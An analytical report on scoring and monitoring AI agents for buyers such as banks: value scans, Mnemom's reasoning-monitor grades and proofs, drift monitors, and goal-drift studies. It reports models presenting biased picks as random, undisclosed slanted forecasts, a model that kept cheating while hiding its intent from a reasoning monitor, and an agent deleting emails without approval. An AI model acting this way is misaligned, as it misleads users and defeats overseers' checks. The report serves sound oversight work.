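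These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The second prompt also included a statement that the decision was subjective, which may have made the models more likely to rely on their own preferences.

All five models were more likely to refuse to give advice when the question involved recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of them also changed their reasons, describing the choice as a personal decision in 96 to 99% of refusals for the most preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 51 to 61% for the least preferred quarter. A user could not see this pattern from a single refusal.

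The link between stated preferences and behaviour almost disappeared when Slama and colleagues gave the models a reading test with right and wrong answers. They told each model that correct answers would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two models scored slightly higher for recipients they preferred, one scored slightly lower, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the first two, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred.

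Slama and colleagues also ran the models as agents with tools on 53 general tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks, for the five most and five least preferred recipients. They found no significant effect, but 2,650 runs per model on the general tasks are far too few to detect a gap of 0.6 percentage points. The researchers also note that they did not directly measure sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

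In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that a model's preferences can affect its answer even when the user asks for a neutral one. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then asked them in a separate conversation to choose at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models chose their preferred activities more often, even when they had a clock they could have used to randomise. These models mostly presented their choices as random.

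Another of their tests is closer to a bank's business. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. It mostly failed to disclose the influence. GPT models showed no such bias. Betley and colleagues inferred Claude's preference from the forecasts rather than measuring it beforehand, so the test shows that a model's values can distort its advice, but not that a questionnaire would have predicted the distortion. The biases they found were often small, and they created all the tasks for the study.

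They also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This fits poorly with Zhou and Ackerman's result, and a money transfer is much closer to a bank agent's job than an essay is. A larger study of that kind would be more useful to buyers than another questionnaire.

With that exception, a model's preferences seem to matter most when it has to choose between options and none is plainly right, and little when it only has to do a defined job well. If so, those preferences pose little risk to the bank when an agent looks up balances, and more when it has discretion over refunds or over which complaint to handle first.

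Predictions based on a questionnaire can be wrong even when the behavior is a choice between options. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' questionnaire answers to predict their choices in economic games. It examined only the last round of each game, where a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the money the model itself received. The size of the errors about the partner's money and the environment varied by game and model.

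### From the model to the agent

Most of this evidence comes from models without the harness that a business would put around them. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents directly, using 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments across 16 fields of work. Each task sets two values against each other without mentioning either, so the agent reveals a priority through the steps it takes. Psychologists checked every task. An LLM judge then read the trace and scored how far the agent had acted on each value, so the judge's errors can affect the scores.

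The researchers gave four models the same items in two forms, as multiple-choice questions for the bare model and as tasks for an agent built on it. The two forms produced strikingly different value profiles. Both the form of the test and the software around the model changed, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference. Either way, a buyer can't assume that a value scan predicts what an agent will do, because the scan uses questions and the agent will be doing tasks.

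Dong and colleagues then ran three models in four harnesses each. On what appears to be a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 scored 4.08 for discomfort with ambiguity in a basic harness and 8.48 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. A rater therefore can't measure a harness's effect on one model and use it to correct the scores of every other model.

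Some of the smaller shifts may be noise. Each task covers two of the 332 values, and each value's score rests on an average of about 26 tasks. With so few tasks, ordinary variation between runs could produce a one-point difference between harnesses. In Dong and colleagues' results, 26% of the ranges between harnesses are under one point.

Another 48% lie between one and two points, where noise could still explain part of the difference. Swings of four points are much harder to explain as noise.

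The researchers also say that changing the harness moves values about as much as changing the model family, but the comparison is uneven. They compare how much single values change between harnesses with how much models' averages over many values differ, and averages always vary less. In their results on everyday values, the 14 models differ by 1.6 to 4.5 points on each value. The choice of model probably still matters more than the choice of harness, but the harness matters enough to make a score that ignores it unreliable.

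A bank might care more about how the agents treated privacy, which a scan limited to questions about countries and kayaks would have missed. In the basic harness, all 14 models ranked privacy among the bottom three of 14 everyday values when it conflicted with another.

Dong and colleagues also tried to change the agents' priorities. They chose a target order for five moral values, far from each model's usual one, and supplied it either in the prompt or as a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads through its harness. The prompt put an average of 1.3 of the five values in the right place. The skill averaged 3.7 in the best harness for each model, and GPT-5.4 in Codex reproduced the whole target order. The prompt's weak effect fits with what Mahajan and colleagues found when they wrote each model's own stated ranking into its instructions. The model's choices in the dilemmas often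 moved further from that ranking.

### What a certificate would have to cover

Even an accurate scan of GPT-5.4 might give the bank little information about an agent that runs on it. To support a certificate for the agent, a tester would have to run the agent itself, with its real instructions, tools and skills, on cases like the ones it will handle. For refunds, the tester could write pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's apparent nationality and compare how often the agent pays for each nationality.

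Such a test is larger than a questionnaire but feasible. Suppose an agent grants 80% of refund requests from one group and 75% from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 1,100 requests from each group. The result would apply only to refunds and to those groups. It wouldn't show how the agent gives investment advice, where Betley and colleagues found a quite different bias.

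Without such a test, a wrong score could cost the developer or the bank money, while the seller of the scan collects its fee either way. The developer could lose a sale because a forced choice produced an alarming ranking of nationalities that has no effect on the agent's work. Or the bank could accept a clean scan, full of "no preference" answers, and later have to compensate customers whom the agent had treated worse than others.

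The certificate would also have to list the model version, the harness and every skill the tester used. It should lapse when any of them changes, which could happen whenever someone at the bank installs a new skill.

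## Mnemom's bond-style rating and its cryptographic proofs

Mnemom sells software that observes an agent at work instead of relying on questionnaires, and turns the results into a letter grade like those on bonds. It also attaches cryptographic proofs to its verdicts so that customers can check part of the rating process. The company is small: the four projects it displays first on the code-sharing site GitHub have no more than seven stars each. But the software avoids one weakness of the value scans, because it observes the whole agent, with its real instructions and tools.

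### From a card to a grade

Alex Garden's February 2026 post for Mnemom, *Building Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents*, gives the example of a customer support agent. The agent starts with an "Alignment Card", a file that sets out what it may and may not do. The agent may read tickets, draft replies and pass a case to a human, but it must not access payment data or issue refunds. The card also lists accuracy, empathy and privacy as the agent's values.

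Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent writes in its reasoning that it could call the payments system. The agent's traffic runs through Mnemom's gateway, which sends a copy of the reasoning to a second language model. In the example on the package page for Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol*, the second model is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The second model compares the reasoning with the card and returns a list of concerns, each with a category and a severity. Fixed rules convert the list into one of three verdicts: "clear", "review needed" or "boundary violation". In Garden's example, the model reports one high-severity concern, that the agent considered using the payments system, and the verdict is "boundary violation".

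The second model makes mistakes, as all LLM judges do. *Building a Live Adversarial Arena for AI Safety Testing* (Garden, 2026) reports that the monitoring detected 91.8% of attacks in the company's own tests, but gives no false alarm rate.

Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol* (2026), the documentation for this part of the product, says that the product analyses an agent's thinking before the agent acts. Whether the analysis finishes in time depends on the set-up. It takes about two seconds, and Garden writes that the gateway passes on the model's response without delay while the analysis runs in the background. A harness that carries out tool calls as soon as they arrive could therefore make the payment before the analysis finishes. In March Garden described a separate check that rejects requests naming a forbidden tool. This is probably the better protection against a wrong payment, since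 it doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

The verdicts accumulate into a score from 0 to 1,000 and a grade, on a scale that in February ran from AAA to CCC. Owners can display the grade as a badge.

### What the proofs cover

Mnemom attaches evidence to each verdict using four techniques, which it calls cryptographic attestation. One is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Mnemom signs every verdict, so nobody without the secret key can forge one or change it unnoticed.

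The next two techniques protect the record as a whole using hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so changing one verdict breaks every later link. A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints of all the entries in pairs, then keeps combining the results until a single fingerprint, called the root, remains. Mnemom can show that a verdict is among 1,000 in the tree by supplying only about ten fingerprints.

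Finally, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a program ran correctly on some data without revealing the data. Mnemom's program reapplies the fixed rules to the list of concerns and shows that they lead to the stated verdict.

Together, the techniques can prove that a verdict follows from the judging model's output under Mnemom's rules, and that nobody has altered the verdict since the company signed it. They don't prove that the judging model read the agent's reasoning correctly, and the company doesn't claim they do. Garden writes in *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment* that the model can miss a violation, misjudge its severity or report a problem that doesn't exist.

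The zero-knowledge proof starts from a file of concerns and would work just as well if an employee had typed the file by hand, so it doesn't prove that Mnemom ran the analysis. Garden overstates what the proofs do elsewhere in the same post, writing that they remove customers' need to trust that Mnemom "actually ran the analysis".

Garden estimates that proving the judging model produced the file would take several hours and cost $1,000 to $10,000 per proof, compared with about half a cent for a proof of the rules. That proof would show only which output the model produced, and the output could still be wrong. Mnemom's decision to omit it is therefore reasonable, as long as buyers understand what the cheaper proof covers.

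Mnemom also proves only the violations and a random 10% of the other verdicts, although Garden introduces the system as evidence that "every integrity verdict was honestly computed". A buyer has more to fear from a violation that somebody has relabelled as "clear", which would be proved only if it was sampled. If someone inside the company relabelled ten violations, the chance that the sample would miss them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For 50 it would be about 0.5%. So the sampling is a good deterrent against large-scale cheating but a weak one against relabelling a few verdicts. Mnemom also runs the sampling itself.

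The sampling rate may differ between agents. According to Glama's *Is It Trust Ready*, a listing of Mnemom's public tools, each agent's record has one field for whether proof capture is on and another for a sampling rate between 0 and 100%. Only the agent's owner sees these fields, so a bank should ask its supplier for both.

The hash chain and the Merkle tree don't prevent Mnemom from altering its own records. Because it holds the signing key and publishes the root, it could in principle rebuild the whole record, sign it again and publish a new root. An outsider would notice only by comparing the new root with an old copy. Garden acknowledges that a compromised operator could publish a different root, and suggests recording roots on a blockchain as future work. The ordinary check of a rating tests the chain and the root but not the signature, according to *Mnemom*, an entry in the Drio software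 registry updated on 12 June 2026.

The proofs also depend on the software that generates them. Garden named the program RISC Zero in a post of 20 February and a different one, SP1, in a post of 23 February. Engineers have formally verified parts of a version of SP1, and an article by Cody Gunton on an Ethereum Foundation site describes known limits and newly found gaps in that work. These gaps don't necessarily mean the software is flawed. For a buyer of trust scores, the judging model is a much more likely source of error than the proof software.

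Within these limits, the evidence could be useful in a dispute. Each certificate contains a hash of the reasoning that the judging model was supposed to read. If a bank and its supplier disagree about a refund, the supplier can hand over the reasoning, and the bank can hash it and compare the result with the certificate to confirm that the text is the original. An ordinary log wouldn't give the bank that assurance, because the supplier could have edited it.

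Garden's legal claim for the certificates is less sound. The post presents them as exceeding the audit trails that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but Article 50 mainly covers telling people when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-made content. Article 12 covers logging for high-risk systems.

### Five weights and two agents

Garden published the weights of the individual rating on 23 February 2026. If each component runs from 0 to 1, the score is

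$$S = 1000\,(0.4\,I + 0.2\,C + 0.2\,D + 0.1\,T + 0.1\,H)$$

Here $I$ is the integrity ratio, apparently the share of checks that end in "clear". $C$ is compliance, which gives violations less weight as they age. $D$ is drift stability, meaning how steady the agent's behaviour has been. $T$ is the completeness of its traces, and $H$ is coherence, presumably how well its declared values fit those of the agents it works with.

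These weights may be out of date. The registry entry from June lists an open rubric that contains the current weights and grade scale, with a version number that changes when the method does. This is a strength because a buyer can find out which rules produced a grade. The scale has already changed at least once. Glama's undated listing, *Mnemom*, gives grades from AAA to D, plus NR (presumably "not rated").

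The February weights show how such a formula can penalize serious and trivial failures equally. In 1,000 checks each, one agent might have ten trivial lapses, such as using a harmless tool that isn't on its card, while another might try ten times to reach payment data that its card forbids. If all twenty cases count as violations, both agents have an integrity ratio of 0.99, so each loses four points out of 1,000 on the component with the largest weight.

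Severity does matter at an earlier stage. The rules that produce a verdict take it into account, so a trivial lapse may end as "review needed" while an attempt to reach payment data ends as a violation. The effect on the score then depends largely on compliance, for which the February post gives a weight but no formula. For illustration, suppose that each new violation takes 0.05 off compliance, that this penalty halves every 30 days, and that both agents have full marks for the other three components:

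| Treatment of the ten incidents | Agent with trivial lapses | Agent that tried to reach payment data |
|---|---|---|
| All count as violations, and all happened today | 896 | 896 |
| The trivial ones end as "review needed" and cost nothing | 1,000 | 896 |
| All count as violations; the payment ones happened 90 days ago and the trivial ones today | 896 | 983.5 |

In the last row, the agent that tried to reach payment data has the better score. Mnemom's actual formula for compliance may weight incidents by severity, which would help. But compliance is worth only 200 points, so these two agents could never be more than 204 points apart, however serious the incidents.

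Under these weights, an agent that broke its rules on every check would score nothing for integrity or compliance, but it could still collect 400 points for being steady, well documented and compatible with the agents it works with. Mnemom can, however, automatically stop an agent after a run of violations. *AgentAudit* caps the total score when a critical component fails, but Garden describes no such cap for individual agents.

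Mnemom's rating for groups of agents comes closer. Garden's *Building Trust Systems for AI Agent Teams* gives 25% of the weight to member quality, and a weak member lowers that part more than a strong one raises it. Applying the same principle to a single agent's worst incidents would separate the two agents in the example much better.

Mnemom offers a separate risk assessment for particular actions. Garden writes that the assessment weights compliance heavily for financial transactions. A bank deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds should ask for this assessment, though most people will see the grade on the badge instead.

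### The owner's influence on the grade

The rating measures whether an agent keeps to its card, which the agent's owner can write. If the owner of the support agent moved refunds from the forbidden list to the permitted one, the same refund would no longer break a rule. Two agents that behave identically can therefore get different grades, so a buyer learns very little from a grade without seeing the card. The agent with the stricter card is likely to get the worse grade.

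Since March 2026, correcting the card can also remove past violations from the score. Garden explains that when a developer added a new tool and forgot to list it, the monitor recorded violations, and the score stayed low even after the developer fixed the card. Mnemom now lets such violations count as "card gaps", recalculates the score without them, and by default waits 24 hours before reporting a tool it hasn't seen before. The change is fair to honest developers, but if an owner can reclassify violations without anyone else's approval, they can also do it just to get a better grade.

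A grade can also carry over to what is effectively a different agent. According to Glama, Mnemom identifies a named agent by a hash of its access key and its name. The developer can replace the model, the harness or the instructions without changing either. The drift component may detect the change, but the agent keeps its history. A developer could presumably also escape a poor record by registering the same agent under a new name.

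Owners also have some control over what the public sees. The entry from June describes publication as standard for every registered agent, while Glama notes that an owner can opt out. If owners of badly rated agents opt out more often, the public directory will make rated agents look better than they are.

### What written reasoning leaves out

All of this depends on the agent's written reasoning. Mnemom acknowledges that hostile content can fool the judging model and that its software can't analyse models whose reasoning is hidden. The company also keeps a signed public list of its product's known limitations. A deeper problem would remain even if the judging model were perfect, because the reasoning a model writes may not determine its action.

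Research in 2025 and 2026 found that models' written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught much more cheating than one that saw only its actions. That year, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Training can make the omissions worse. The OpenAI researchers also penalized a model during training for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model largely stopped stating that intention but went on cheating, so someone monitoring only its reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

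Mnemom doesn't train the agents it rates, so installing its software won't by itself teach an agent to hide its intentions. But developers have an incentive to improve their agents' grades, and one who trained an agent to get a better grade would be penalising the model for what it writes, as the OpenAI researchers did. Rewriting the agent's instructions until the grade improved might have a similar but weaker effect. In either case, the grade could rise while the agent's conduct stayed the same.

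The scoring may also favour agents that write less. In Garden's example, the agent gets a violation for considering the payments system, before it has done anything. An agent that writes down a forbidden option to reject it could also get one if the judging model misreads it. Glama lists checks with "insufficient thinking" among those that Mnemom leaves out of the score, so those checks don't lower the integrity score of an agent that writes almost nothing, though it may lose some of the 100 points for complete traces. Mnemom reports how many checks it left out and why, so a buyer can see whether a AAA is based on 900 checks out of 1,000 or on 90.

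### Testing the bond scale

Garden compares the individual ratings with FICO, an American consumer credit score, and the team ratings with Moody's, the bond rating agency. Outsiders can test bond grades because a borrower either pays on time or defaults. Rating agencies count the later defaults in each grade and publish the results, so investors can see how well the grades predicted default.

Garden's posts and the later listings don't report how often Mnemom's AAA and CCC agents went on to cause serious incidents, or define the event that would correspond to a bond default. Mnemom could hardly have had such figures in February, when the ratings were about a week old. But it was already using letter grades that suggest a track record to anyone who knows them from bonds.

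Staking Rewards, which rates cryptocurrency investments on a similar scale, has handled the same lack of data better. It defines the event as a permanent loss of deposited capital within six months. It warns that it hasn't calibrated its grades to precise probabilities of default and plans to count incidents in each grade as data come in.

Businesses can already base decisions on Mnemom's grades. For example, a developer can set its release process to block any team of agents with a score below 700 or a grade below A. If the grade is lower than the agents deserve, the developer loses time and perhaps a sale. If it is higher than they deserve, a bank may give the agents access to refunds and later have to compensate customers. Mnemom charges the organisation that owns the rated agent, and anyone can read a published rating for free.

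A proper test would need many agents. If 1% of AAA agents and 3% of BBB agents cause a costly incident within a year, a researcher would need about 770 agents in each grade to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The incident data would also have to come from a source other than Mnemom's monitor, such as records of refunds paid in error or insurance claims. If the researcher counted later violations found by the same judging model, a strong correlation between grades and violations might show only that the model keeps making the same mistakes.

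## AegentIQ and the sale of drift monitoring

Zypero Intellect, like Mnemom, compares its rating with FICO credit scores. It promotes AegentScore, the main output of its monitoring product AegentIQ, as "the FICO score for AI Agents". A bank can get the score without adding code to its agent. The bank exports the agent's records, and the software searches the full output history for anomalies and shifts, updates the rating and gives the reasons for each interaction's score.

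This lets a risk team start without help from engineers, but AegentIQ can only assess what the bank exports. If the export includes the agent's replies but not its tool calls, nobody can tell from it whether the agent paid a refund it told a customer about.

Zypero Intellect calls AegentIQ independent. According to IBM's directory entry *Zypero Intellect Pte. Ltd*, the company also designs, implements and repairs agent deployments. The entry is based on information from the company, which IBM says it hasn't validated. A bank should therefore ask whether Zypero Intellect scores agents that it built or hopes to be paid to fix.

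The security company Aurva collects more specific evidence by recording the databases, network destinations, files, commands and credentials that an agent uses. Its product page, *Intent Drift*, gives the example of a payments agent that contacts a payroll database and an unfamiliar outside address, both for the first time. The software reports this as "material intent drift". A bank can act on that alert immediately by asking why a payments agent needs payroll data, but it would have to do more work to interpret a fall in a general score.

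### Four changes with one name

Zypero Intellect promises to catch "behavioural drift" before it becomes a risk, but researchers use that term for different problems. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses it for a supplier's unannounced change to a hosted model, and *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses it for an agent losing sight of its goal. In *Agentic drift*, an article for IBM, Mirza applies one term to model updates, shifts in training data and changes in the business.

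At least four kinds of change could affect the bank's agent. The supplier may alter the model. Customers may start asking different questions, for example after the bank raises its fees. Memory and text may build up over a long session until the agent loses an earlier instruction. Or the agent may stop pursuing the goal that the bank gave it. The bank needs to know which change has happened, because an altered model requires new tests, while a surge of questions about fees may require no change to the agent.

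A small vendor, ZemiData, offers a useful contrast to the other two. As ZemiData's *Agent Drift Monitoring* explains, its product records live sessions but also puts a fixed set of tests to the agent on a schedule and compares the results with a frozen record of its behaviour on day one. The evidence that each product collects suggests what it could detect:

| Change | AegentIQ, from exported records | Aurva, from systems used | ZemiData, from repeated tests |
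|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier alters the model | Yes, if outputs change enough | Yes, if the model's name or the agent's use of systems changes | Yes, if the tests cover the affected behaviour |
| Inputs change | Yes, but the shift may look like a fault in the agent | Partly, through volume and the mix of systems | No, because the tests stay the same |
| Memory and context build up | Only if the export includes whole sessions | Only if the agent uses new systems or unusual volumes | Probably not, unless the tests run in long sessions |
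| Agent leaves its goal | Only if a metric compares its conduct with the goal | Yes, if it goes somewhere new, but probably not if it misuses familiar tools | Only if a test recreates the circumstances |

### When the supplier changes the model

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) showed early on that a model can change greatly under the same name. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version classified almost every number as composite, so it scored about 50% because half the numbers were prime. It would have scored very well on a list with few primes. How much drift a tester finds can therefore depend heavily on the choice of questions.

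Over the same period, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A drift monitor would flag that improvement too. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters to about four, so even a monitor that tracked only output length would have detected the change.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes to models that providers might not have announced. They tracked 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes at seven of the ten providers. They sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible first pieces of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they used a statistical test to check whether the averages had moved by more than chance would explain.

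Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods the researchers tested. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, which was true of 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models. It also responds to harmless changes in hardware or software, so an alarm doesn't mean the model has become worse.

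A bank could use such an alarm as a cheap signal to rerun its own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets the customer's standards. But a customer can block an update only if the supplier announces it and keeps the old version available.

### When a long session loses an instruction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction to wait in 28 of those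 30. When the user repeated that instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

In a larger set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. The results varied widely, with GPT-5.4 mini keeping between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about 81% of 269 user instructions survived in 44 sessions of real work. Test design may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues mostly inserted a single rule into a very long record of other work. Even in the real sessions, though, rules about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a description from its own half-finished work, which may contain no trace of a prohibition.

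Drift monitors could easily miss this failure. If the agent normally deletes emails after getting approval, a deletion without approval would look ordinary in a record of the systems and commands it uses. To detect the failure, AegentIQ would need the original instruction in the exported data and a metric that compared it with the deletion. Wang and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, storing the user's rules separately and adding them back after each compaction, which preserved over 90% of them.

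### When an agent leaves its goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, also tested whether agents abandon a goal that is still in their instructions. They put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while emails and news stories pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit. The researchers measured goal drift as the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the original goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. An agent that put 80% of its budget into such stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

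When the instructions stated the goal in an ordinary way, drift scores after 30 rounds were between 0.51 and 0.93 for a profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. The scores fell sharply when the instructions told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other. A bank that finds its agent drifting might therefore fix this by rewriting a vague instruction.

In a harder test, the agent had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before the switch, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old ones. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong ones, so a monitor that counts only new actions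 would miss much of the drift.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues also replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they filled the phase with examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies, drift increased. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

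*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the share-trading test with newer models. Under the original pressure, all except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds. But some of these models continued GPT-4o mini's mistakes when they took over a session in which it had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to it. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered well, so the effect depends on the task.

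A bank that upgrades its model in the middle of a long case could have this problem. If it also started a new baseline at the upgrade, that baseline would include the inherited mistake as normal behaviour, so the monitor would report no drift.

Coding agents drifted much faster in one experiment. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with an instruction that favoured one value over another and code comments that argued for the opposite choice. When the instruction favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task, though a second check found no deliberate violations at the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke that instruction. The GPT-5 mini result is good evidence for testing agents over long runs, because a check on the first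 task would have missed the problem.

Here, GPT-5 mini drifted towards stronger security. In the emergency-room simulation, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, so an agent that gave priority to the sickest counted as drifting. Measuring drift shows whether an agent departed from its instruction, but someone still has to decide whether the instruction was good.

### From a baseline to an alarm

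Zypero Intellect doesn't explain in its listing how it calculates drift. The usual method has four steps, and two published designs show how it works. *Runtime Intent Drift* (Mandal) describes Aurva's design as a proposal with a tested prototype. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) presents the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures, such as the similarity of answers and the order of tool calls.

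The monitor starts by recording a baseline of normal behaviour. Mandal proposes at least seven days and 20 relevant events for most signals, while Rath uses an agent's first 20 interactions, which are so few that they can easily miss normal behaviour. If an agent properly uses a tool in 5% of its interactions, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the tool never appears in the first 20, and its first normal use would then look new. Mandal acknowledges that even seven days is too short to learn weekly or seasonal patterns, so a month-end job could also set off an alarm.

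Next, the monitor measures the distance between recent behaviour and the baseline. For categories such as databases or tools, Mandal uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p_i$ is the baseline share of category $i$, $q_i$ its recent share and $m_i$ the average of the two, the distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose an agent sends 95% of its requests to service A and 5% to service B. If the split changes to 90% and 10%, the distance is about 0.007. If the shares swap, the distance rises to about 0.71, even though the agent hasn't contacted a new service.

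The monitor then combines the distances and applies a threshold. One unusual event may affect several measures, so Mandal limits how much they can jointly raise the combined score. Three groups of signals with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would combine to 0.79 if they were independent, but Mandal caps the total at 0.15 above the highest score, which gives 0.65. Rath uses an index in which higher scores mean more stability, with 1 for perfect stability, and counts it as drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

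When the monitor raises an alarm, a person decides what it means. In Mandal's design, new behaviour joins the baseline only after a reviewer approves it. This is sensible, because automatic updates could gradually add an attacker's activity to the baseline.

Mandal tested Aurva's prototype by inserting artificial drift into records from six simulated workloads. In 16 cases, familiar actions occurred in a new combination. A version that checked each signal separately detected one of these cases, and a version that also checked combinations detected all 16. But Mandal writes that the prototype can't detect an agent that pursues the wrong goal with familiar tools, and that no evaluation so far has included a valid case of intent drift. Aurva advertises the product with the line "Detect when agents drift from purpose." The published tests support only the claim that it can detect unusual use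 of systems.

Rath's results are even further from real use, because all 847 workflows were simulated. Task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in simulated agents that had drifted. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so a bank can't use them to predict how often its own agents will drift.

### Constant errors and rare ones

Drift monitoring doesn't catch behaviour that was wrong from the start. If the bank's agent has always refused valid refunds to one group of customers, those refusals are part of the baseline, and the agent may get a perfect score for stability. Mnemom's drift component has the same weakness. Mazeika and colleagues found stable preferences during long software tasks, but that stability wouldn't reassure a bank if the preferences were bad to begin with. The bank has to test whether the agent behaves correctly before monitoring it for changes.

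Rare failures create a different problem, even for a very accurate detector. Suppose the bank's agents handle 100,000 sessions a day and ten of them go badly wrong. A detector catches 99% of the bad sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. The daily number of alarms is

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990 \approx 1{,}010$$

Only about ten of these alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the bank needs more than ten people working full time, and they will find nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100. They may well start to dismiss alarms without reading them. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

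Tests with a lot of artificial drift can hide this problem. Mandal's injection rate was 15%. If 15% of sessions were bad, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per 100,000 ordinary sessions, which a headline accuracy figure doesn't show.

Monitoring daily totals would produce fewer alarms, but it could miss the ten bad sessions. If the agents normally grant refunds in 5% of sessions, the daily total of 5,000 refunds will vary by about 70 in either direction by chance alone, so ten wrongful refunds would not stand out. Totals are much better for detecting a change that affects many sessions, such as a new model that refuses one in ten valid claims. For rare events, an alert when an agent accesses a database for the first time may work better, provided the agent normally uses a small, stable set of databases.

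### Predicting value drift in a maze

*Moral Anchor System* (Ravindran, 2025) makes the more ambitious claim that software can predict and prevent value drift in AI agents. The system represents an agent's values as three numbers, for usefulness, empathy and obedience to rules, and a small neural network forecasts how these numbers will change. In the abstract, Ravindran reports 85% detection accuracy and a false alarm rate that falls to 8%.

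The experiment used a simple learning program, not a language model, which had to find its way through a five-by-five maze. Ravindran simulated drift by adding noise to the program's table of learned values. Across the reported settings, the system detected 64 to 73% of drifted steps and raised false alarms on 55 to 59% of normal ones. An alarm that went off at random on 56% of steps would catch about 56% of drifted steps, so the system did only modestly better than chance.

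On the usual definition of accuracy, the reported 85% can't come from these results. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of drifted steps that the system caught (at most 73%) and the share of normal steps that it didn't flag (at most 45%), so it can't exceed 73%.

The claim about prevention has a similar problem. Ravindran's "drift reduction" of up to 73% is the detection rate renamed, and none of the reported measures shows how far in advance the system gave a warning. Ravindran acknowledges that language models may require further validation. At the bank, a false alarm rate of 56% would mean about 56,000 false alarms a day.

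### What a credit score has that AegentScore lacks

A FICO score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall seriously behind on a debt within about two years. Lenders have recorded millions of such defaults, so statisticians can choose the weights that best predicted them and then check the score against new borrowers.

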